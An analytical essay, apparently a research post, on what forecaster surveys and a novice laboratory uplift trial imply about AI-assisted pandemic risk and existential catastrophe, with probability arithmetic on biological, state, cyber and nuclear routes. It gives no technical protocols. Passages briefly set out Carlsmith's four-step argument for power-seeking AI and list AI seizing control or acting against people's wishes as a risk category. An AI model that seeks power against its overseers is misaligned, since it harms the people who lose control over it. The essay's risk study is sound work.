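The virologists' error came almost entirely from overestimating novices. They expected nearly a third of the control arm to finish, perhaps because people who have cultured cells for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected AI to multiply success by only 1.3, very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling all five tasks. The superforecasters' estimate of this ratio was less accurate, although they predicted the success rates better.

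This result does not show that superforecasters are the better guide to biological risk in general. Parry and colleagues tested differences between the groups and found none that were statistically significant. They call the ranking of the groups robust because it held in more than 75% of resamples of the data, but it could still have failed in almost a quarter of them. All 77 people also forecast the same trial, so a group that happened to expect a low number would look skilled.

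The trial contradicted the forecast success rates much more clearly than the forecast ratio. The 95% interval for its risk ratio extends to 2.62, so it includes even a ratio of 2.25. The two median forecasts differ by 15 percentage points, and an uplift of that size is well above the upper limit of the trial's interval for uplift, about 7 points.

Across the surveys, forecasters expected AI models to take years longer than they did to match virologists at answering questions, but overestimated how much such models would help novices in a laboratory. These opposite errors partly cancel in a risk estimate, but there is no reason to expect that to continue.

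### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. In his post for METR, Righetti writes that several people revised their estimates "somewhat downwards", which seems fair.

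The trial may not explain the whole fall, because respondents also saw one another's forecasts before they answered again. Someone who had estimated 1% and saw that most others were far lower had a reason to lower their estimate regardless of the trial's result. The 15 people who had predicted that result most accurately had the least reason to be surprised by it, so their revisions are a rough test of whether surprise caused the fall. Six of them lowered their risk estimates, eight made no change and one raised theirs, which is close to the proportions in the whole group. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger relative fall than everyone else's. With only 15 people this could easily be chance, but if surprise had driven the revisions, we would expect their median to have fallen less than everyone else's.

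Parry and colleagues' definition of "human-caused" also covers laboratory accidents, not just deliberate releases. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and the trial didn't change that half, the estimated risk from misuse fell by two-thirds, from 0.15% to 0.05%. If accidents made up very little of the original figure, the estimated risk from misuse fell by about a third. The medians don't show which is closer, so both 0.3% and 0.2% need adjustment before going into a misuse estimate.

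### Five times the success, about twice the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the outbreak risk under several possible results of a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of each arm succeeded. With the control arm still at 5%, it was 0.7% if 25% of the AI arm succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. The 0.3% here is a conditional forecast, separate from the 0.3% that respondents gave before they learned the original trial's result.

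One way to measure how strongly risk follows success is:

responsiveness = log(risk multiple) ÷ log(success multiple)

A value of 1 means risk rises in proportion to success, and 0 means it doesn't rise at all. The same scale can be applied to Righetti's model of lone attackers, in which the success rate of science graduates rises from 1% to 11%.

| Source | Success multiplied by | Yearly risk | Risk multiplied by | Responsiveness |
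|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, 5% to 25% | 5 | 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| Parry and colleagues, 5% to 50% | 10 | 0.3% to 1.3% | 4.3 | 0.64 |
| Righetti, full scenario | 11 | 0.15% to 1.05% | 7 | 0.81 |
| Righetti, graduates' laboratory success only | 11 | 0.15% to 0.47% | 3.1 | 0.48 |

The estimate in Righetti's full scenario changes much more steeply than the forecasters' estimates did, but that scenario also changes several other assumptions, including how many people try. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, his model's estimate responds slightly less than the forecasters' did. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what else would be true if novices succeeded more often. Forecasters could include those other changes in their answers, but they didn't have to say whether they had.

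A straight line fits the three conditional forecasts well:

yearly risk (%) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × percentage of the AI arm that succeeds

This gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, about 0.2 percentage points of the risk come from accidents, states and people who are already skilled. The rest comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success, from 0.1% to 0.5% when success goes from 5% to 25%. Forecasters could therefore expect a fivefold increase in capable novices to multiply the risk from novices by five but only roughly double the total risk. Similarly, in Righetti's model, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the starting risk. Three medians are too few to establish that anyone reasoned this way, but forecasters could consider a novice trial relevant even if their estimates of total risk respond weakly to it.

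It also shows what the relative figures leave out. Going from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 0.4 percentage points, one extra outbreak every 250 years. Righetti's full scenario adds 0.9 points, or one every 110 years or so, even though it starts from half the risk and leaves out accidents and states. (It does count smaller epidemics, which makes the event more likely.)

### Why the revision was small

A small revision may have been the right response to weak evidence. In the trial, four participants finished with AI and five without. These counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the success rate, when each hypothesis uses the control-arm success rate that best fits the data. Someone who had thought the two equally probable would then lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 28%. By the same method, the counts are nearly 40 times as likely under no effect as under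 a fivefold increase. People who had feared a huge effect from the models of mid-2025 should therefore have revised much more than people who had expected a modest one.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise rules out only a large effect, with some confidence. The forecasts were also for 2028, when attackers will have had nearly three years of newer models.

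But weak evidence can't be the whole explanation, because respondents did change their minds about novices. Parry and colleagues report that estimates of novices' ability to complete a full virus protocol fell by notably more than estimates of outbreak risk. Most respondents also thought that success in the trial was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza. So they accepted that the trial measured something real about would-be attackers, but doubted that much of the danger depends on it. This fits the 0.2 points in the line above that don't vary with novices' ability.

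Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already given, probably also played a part. By the same line, someone who expected 27% of the AI arm to succeed should have started at about 0.7% and come down to about 0.3% after learning the true figure. The median respondent started at 0.3% and came down to 0.2%. These medians come from different questions and may not belong to the same person, so they don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but they do suggest that many people settled on a general figure for outbreak risk without working out what their forecast of the trial implied. Few people can intuitively distinguish 0.3% from 0.2%, and Righetti warns in his report that it is hard to tell apart events expected every hundred, thousand or ten thousand years.

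Anchoring could be distinguished from the other explanations by telling a new group the trial's result before asking for their first estimate. If they gave much less than 0.2%, the original respondents had probably stayed too close to their earlier answers. My guess is that they would give a similar figure, since estimates vary much more between individuals than they changed after the trial, but neither survey included this comparison.

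### A rise on one test and a fall on another

In the first survey, the experts raised their estimate fivefold after a strong result on a virology test. In the second, the median estimate fell by a third after a weak result in the laboratory. Both revisions can be reasonable, because a test score and a trial are evidence about the same uncertainty, how much AI helps people make a virus.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk is 2.7% if AI gives real attackers a great deal of help and 0.2% if it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of great help at 4% has an overall risk of:

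4% × 2.7% + 96% × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

A model then matches the top virologists on a test, and the forecaster raises the chance of great help to 52%, which brings the risk to 1.5%. When a laboratory trial finds little benefit, the forecaster applies the same reasoning and lowers the chance of great help to 10%, which reduces the risk to 0.45%. This is still above the original 0.3% because the trial cancelled most, but not all, of the increase that followed the test score. Righetti similarly writes in his post for METR that the real result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the benchmarks.

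The real estimates didn't follow this path. o3 had met the virology condition months before FRI began the second survey. If the new respondents had agreed with the experts in the first survey, they should have started near 1.5%, but their median was 0.3%. They were different people, and some may not have known about the virology result. Others may have taken new safeguards into account, which the first group had thought would remove most of the added risk. The 1.5% may also never have been a reliable guide to what people would believe once the condition was met. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a much better test than comparing two groups.

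Conditional forecasts also have a general weakness, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. People who ask for them usually want to know what a condition would cause, but the forecasts also reflect whatever tends to accompany it. If an AI model had matched top virologists by early 2026, most respondents would have concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought. They could reasonably have raised their estimate for 2028 for that reason alone, even if they believed that skill at virology questions would not help an attacker. The fivefold increase is therefore not an estimate of the risk that such a model would itself add, and withholding the model would not necessarily reverse the increase.

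### What they expect from the next trial

After learning the 2025 result, most respondents lowered their forecasts for future trials. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They now expect a lower success rate from AI-assisted novices in 2030 than they had expected from unaided novices in 2025.

Forecasters may have overcorrected. The same kinds of people had earlier underestimated AI, expecting it to take until after 2030 to match a top virology team, and Parry and colleagues wonder whether the laboratory forecasts will also prove too low. SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the participants' conversations with the models and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, success rates could rise faster than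 the respondents expect.

The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range reflects how closely the respondents agreed, and the results of a real trial would vary much more. If the true success rate were 7%, a repeat with 77 people in the AI arm could easily produce from 2 to 10 successes, or 3% to 13%. A single result of 12% or 3% would therefore not be a good reason to become more or less worried.

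A 25% success rate, by contrast, would be very hard to attribute to luck, because with 19 successes among 77 people the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 35%. For that case, the respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% a year. Because they gave it in advance, a developer or government can decide now what it would do at that level of risk.

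## From a mass-casualty attack to an existential catastrophe

The outbreaks in these forecasts are far too small to threaten human survival. A death toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord says that COVID-19 may have killed more than 25 million people and was still not an existential risk. Uplift trials don't measure what share of mass-casualty outbreaks would become existential catastrophes, so anyone who uses them to argue about AI and human extinction needs to estimate that share separately.

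### How often an outbreak would have to be existential

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next hundred years at 1 in 30. The forecasters who had seen the Active Site result gave a median of 0.2% a year for a mass-casualty outbreak. If that rate held for a century, the chance of at least one outbreak would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

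One in 30 is 3.3%, so nearly a fifth of the centuries with an outbreak would have to end in an existential catastrophe. Some of those centuries would have several outbreaks, so the share per outbreak would be slightly lower, at about 17%.

This is only an illustration, because the two inputs cover different periods and outcomes. The 0.2% is a forecast for 2028 alone, and it includes laboratory accidents and outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. Ord's figure runs to about 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. The annual rate of outbreaks is also unlikely to stay constant. The same forecasters gave a median of 1.3% a year for a world in which half of AI-assisted novices complete the laboratory tasks. At that rate, only about one outbreak in 40 would have to be existential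 to produce Ord's 1 in 30. The same long-run risk can therefore result from different combinations of how often outbreaks happen and how likely each one is to be existential, and uplift trials are evidence only about how often they happen.

Ord also warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. At the constant rate of 0.2%, that range implies that 6% to 53% of outbreaks would be existential catastrophes. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, argues that even a factor of three is surprisingly precise for this subject.

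### The step on which forecasters disagree most

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about several levels of harm in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for engineered pathogens.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
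| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity about a one in five chance of killing 10%, and the experts gave it three in ten. The groups differed far more on whether a pandemic that killed 10% would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the third row by the second puts that chance at about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. A laboratory trial could bring the two groups' estimates in the first row closer together and still leave them far apart on extinction.

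The experts' figures in the last two rows come from only seven people. The organisers left these questions out of the main tournament because they worried that discussing them would produce dangerous ideas. Instead, they asked the questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without collecting written reasons. We therefore know that the groups disagreed about the last step, but not why. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by a factor of about ten, while the experts had slightly raised theirs.

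Track records don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the tournament's short-run questions and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially change either side's views.

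### Where an AI-assisted pandemic belongs

Besides his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, Ord gave 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, but no separate estimate for people misusing AI. His book concentrates on an AI system seizing control of the future, then mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as another threat. MichaelA points out that this leaves it unclear whether misuse is included in the 1 in 10, too small to matter, or missing from the table. A pandemic that someone created with AI help could fit under AI, pandemics, or both.

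Suppose a forecaster gives 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, and each figure includes the same 1 percentage point for AI-assisted pandemics. The two add up to 13.3%, but the true total is 12.3%. If a trial then convinces the forecaster that AI-assisted pandemics are half as likely, the total should fall by 0.5 points. Someone who adjusts both figures without noticing the overlap will subtract a full point from the total. A forecaster could also leave AI-assisted pandemics out of both figures by assuming each time that the other one includes them.

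The tournament had the same problem. Rose Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Participants listed biological weapons among the ways AI might cause extinction. Williams suggests that biorisk experts may also have had an AI releasing a pathogen in mind when they answered the questions about engineered pathogens. If so, some people counted the same scenario under both AI and engineered pathogens. The institute also asked directly for the total risk of extinction, which avoids adding up categories. The superforecasters' median was 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for biology, AI, nuclear weapons and natural events outside biology. Medians needn't add up, and people may have allowed for dangers that nobody listed, but the forecasts for the separate categories still match the total only loosely.

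Another commonly cited estimate leaves misuse out altogether. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. Hadshar sets out the first four steps of his argument, in which each probability assumes the steps before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant kind, capable of planning and acting strategically (65%).
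2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

These multiply to 13.5%. To reach 5%, about 37% of such disasters would have to become existential, so Carlsmith's estimate also depends heavily on how often very serious harm becomes permanent. His argument doesn't involve anyone trying to cause harm, so a novice's success or failure at growing a virus isn't direct evidence on any of the four steps. A null result in a biology trial would be a reason to lower the 5% only if the trial also changed one's view of AI in general.

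Classifying each scenario by who wanted the harm helps avoid double counting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* does this, separating catastrophes that result from human decisions from those in which an AI system seizes power. A terrorist's AI-assisted attack then counts as misuse, but a pathogen that an AI releases for its own purposes does not. The forecaster must still remove AI-assisted attacks from the pandemic estimate before adding the estimates together. Counting only the harm that AI adds also helps. In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly probability of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. Even if attackers then used AI in every attack, the misuse component should include only the extra 0.9 percentage points.

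Survey probabilities for overlapping risk categories can't simply be added together. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks between 2025 and 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports an average probability of catastrophe of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Both categories include weapons and hacking, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is not the sum, 42.5%. If every catastrophe in the second category also belonged to the first, that chance would be only 21.5%.

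These figures also cover harms much milder than extinction. "Catastrophic" in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant, which is 23 times the forecasters' 0.2% for a mass-casualty outbreak. Part of the difference must come from the definition, because a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. Some may also come from comparing an average with a median.

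### What a smaller novice risk does to the total

A trial may barely change a forecaster's total, even if the forecaster has sorted the categories correctly. The table divides a hypothetical 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century by source. In the middle column, the forecaster halves the part that comes from novices using biology after a null result and changes nothing else. In the last column, the forecaster treats the same result as evidence that AI is less capable in general.

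| Source of the catastrophe | Starting estimate | Only novice biology changes | Several terms change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against people's wishes | 8.00% | 8.00% | 7.20% |
| Novices using biology | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Skilled individuals and small teams using biology | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| State programmes | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.81% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Other misuse | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
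| All misuse | 2.00% | 1.95% | 1.74% |
| Total | 10.00% | 9.95% | 8.94% |

The middle column follows from multiplying four numbers:

change in total = total × misuse share × novice share of misuse × proportion removed

If the total risk is 10%, misuse accounts for 20% of it, and novices account for 5% of the misuse component, then halving the novice risk would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points (10% × 20% × 5% × 50%). Removing the novice risk entirely would lower it by only 0.1 points. If novices instead made up half of the misuse component, halving their part would lower the total from 10% to 9.5%, a larger change but still well within most people's uncertainty.

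Novices may account for only a small share of existential misuse, even if they account for a larger share of ordinary outbreaks. An attack that could end humanity would probably require more difficult steps than one that kills 100,000 people, and in Sandberg and Nelson's model, a few strong actors pose more risk than many weak ones when an attack requires many steps. Novices could also most plausibly copy a known pathogen, and humanity has already survived the known ones.

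The novice trials still matter, because an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is well worth preventing even if it has no effect on the chance of extinction. But if someone lowers their estimate of existential risk from 10% to 5% because novices failed in a laboratory, they have either attributed an implausibly large share of that risk to novice biology or drawn a conclusion from the trial about more than novices.

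### When a trial is evidence about more than novices

The forecaster can reasonably draw a wider conclusion. In the last column of the table, the total falls by just over 1 point, about 21 times as much as in the middle column, and most of the fall comes from AI that acts against people's wishes. The forecaster might reason that a model which gives beginners wrong DNA sequences would also mislead an expert team and would make similar mistakes if it acted alone. Almost every row depends on how good the forecaster believes the models are, so one result can change them together.

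The tournament provides some evidence that forecasters think this way. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the original figures cover only extinction caused by AI and the later ones cover extinction from any cause, but beliefs about general capability clearly made a large difference to both groups.

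How far a trial should shift those beliefs depends on why the participants failed. If the model gave wrong advice about cloning, that weakness would matter to anyone who relied on it for similar work. If people failed because they couldn't tell whether their cells were healthy, they lacked practical laboratory skill, which is little evidence about a state laboratory and almost no evidence about hacking. RAND's cybersecurity trial shows why it is risky to generalize too quickly from participants' failures, because agents soon solved the challenges that almost everyone with a chatbot had failed.

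A strong positive result would also be more informative than a null one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has a 40% chance of finding a large uplift if AI is generally very capable at practical science and a 5% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI is very capable.

| Trial result | Probability that AI is very capable |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | 20% |
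| Large uplift | 67% |
| No large uplift | 14% |

A null result lowers the probability by only 6 points, because novices could fail with an excellent model if they used it badly or ran out of time. They would be very unlikely to show a large uplift with a poor model, so a positive result raises the probability by 47 points. The last column of the earlier table therefore probably gives too much weight to a null result, while a trial in which a quarter of AI-assisted novices succeeded would justify a large revision of the estimate.

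Ord's view of misuse has little to do with measured uplift. In his 2024 talk, he said that very few people want to use catastrophic biological weapons, but that the more people who could use them, the greater the chance that one of them wants to. He expected language models to speed up the spread of biotechnology already under way, and so to raise the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed these abilities from the models. Even so, he said that none of his published estimates had moved far, and that the picture for both pandemics and AI was mixed. According to The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still puts the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century at about one in six. He rounds his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so a real rise in bioterrorism could leave them unchanged.

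### Novel agents

Uplift trials use tasks with known solutions, but the most dangerous pathogen might be one that nobody has made. We will probably never have direct evidence of whether AI could help someone make one, because no responsible researcher would build it to see whether it worked. Forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5 could help well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons, although the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Ord worries particularly about experiments that make existing pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, and he thinks pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise.

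Tournament participants disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and about whether anyone could use it successfully. Extinction is also very hard to reach, since a pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, 160 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000. Whether the survivors could rebuild matters for Ord's definition but not for the tournament's.

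In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than "AI doom", and the article's subheading says that a little mathematics shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing off a population is easy for whoever controls it, and that an AI in control would have unlimited time to find the last survivors. That is a good answer if an AI system has taken over, but it doesn't help much with misuse, because a terrorist who releases a virus has no control over the survivors, who can isolate themselves and fight back.

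Some defences also work against unfamiliar pathogens. Ord describes sequencing all the genetic material in waste water samples, which could reveal such a pathogen before anyone has symptoms, and using filters and ultraviolet light to clean the air of many germs at once. If governments deployed these widely, a novel agent would lose part of its advantage over a known one. But Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States, even after COVID-19.

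### Repeated or simultaneous attacks

A laboratory trial tests whether each participant can succeed once. A person who succeeded could do it again, release several pathogens together, or wait until hospitals were full. COVID-19 gives some idea of how vaccine makers and governments would respond. Several vaccines were ready within a year, faster than any before them, but Ord observes that people united against the disease for only a few months before the response split along political and national lines. Vaccine makers and governments might cope much less well with three outbreaks at once. This is an inference from one pandemic, since nobody has seen a simultaneous attack on this scale.

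Independent attackers would almost never cause outbreaks in the same year. If the chance of an outbreak is 0.2% a year, the chance of this happening at least once in a century is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Nearly all the risk of simultaneous outbreaks must therefore come from a single group that plans them or from a common cause, such as imitation of a famous attack or a new open-weight model that enables many people at once. The possibility of a common cause makes novice trials more relevant, because they are evidence about how many people a new model would enable.

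The main reason for doubt is that deliberate attacks of this size are rare. Williams notes that no biological weapon is suspected of ever having killed 100,000 people. The superforecasters expected 0.038 such attacks by non-state actors by 2050, and the biorisk experts' median was zero. The experts also gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. Although that forecast runs to 2100 and isn't limited to weapons, it is hard to reconcile with the median of zero, and the experts may not have compared their two answers.

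### State programmes

The superforecasters thought that states were about four times as likely as everyone else to cause an attack with more than 100,000 deaths, with a median of 0.15 expected attacks by 2050. They expected experts to believe by then that seven countries had biological weapons programmes, and the biorisk experts expected ten or eleven. Of the seven countries the institute asked about, both groups thought experts were most likely to believe this of Russia and North Korea. Secrecy makes these predictions hard to check. Uplift trials provide almost no evidence about such programmes.

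Many forecasters doubted that a state would use such a weapon, because it can't be aimed, is expensive to develop, and is less reliable than bombs and missiles. A contagious disease would also threaten the country that released it. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want a pathogen as a deterrent, or that technology might let a state protect its own people first. The doubters' argument seems stronger for deliberate extinction than for large outbreaks, since few governments could have any reason to want extinction.

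A laboratory accident can release a pathogen without anyone intending harm. The superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes by 2050 that each kill more than 1,000 people, and the biorisk experts expected 0.5. In 2024, Ord described credible investigations as about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A state that used AI to develop deadlier agents for deterrence could therefore start a catastrophe by accident. Whether this counts as misuse is another question of classification, because the state would have used AI to make a weapon but would not have chosen to release it.

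### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists cyberattacks beside biological weapons as the most pressing near-term weapons risks from AI, because both depend heavily on software, can do great damage, and are becoming easier to acquire. The evidence of AI capability is far stronger for network intrusions than for biology, since agents have now completed the hardest simulated networks the UK AI Security Institute has built. But those networks had no security team, and breaking into a network is only the first step towards causing a catastrophe.

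Unlike a virus, which can spread from person to person, a cyberattack would have to stop power, water or food over much of the world to kill most of humanity, and keep them stopped while engineers tried to restore them. No uplift trial or cyber range tests how long a society would take to recover. The MIT survey's damage threshold of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so an attack could exceed it and still be very far from an existential catastrophe.

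A cyberattack might do more harm indirectly, most obviously by starting a nuclear war. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the chance that they cause extinction at 0.074%. On those figures, about one such war in 54 would end in extinction, so a cyberattack that started one would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Ord likewise said in 2024 that nobody knew of a scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. He added that the arsenals would probably grow, perhaps greatly, which would make this route more dangerous even if AI capabilities stayed the same.
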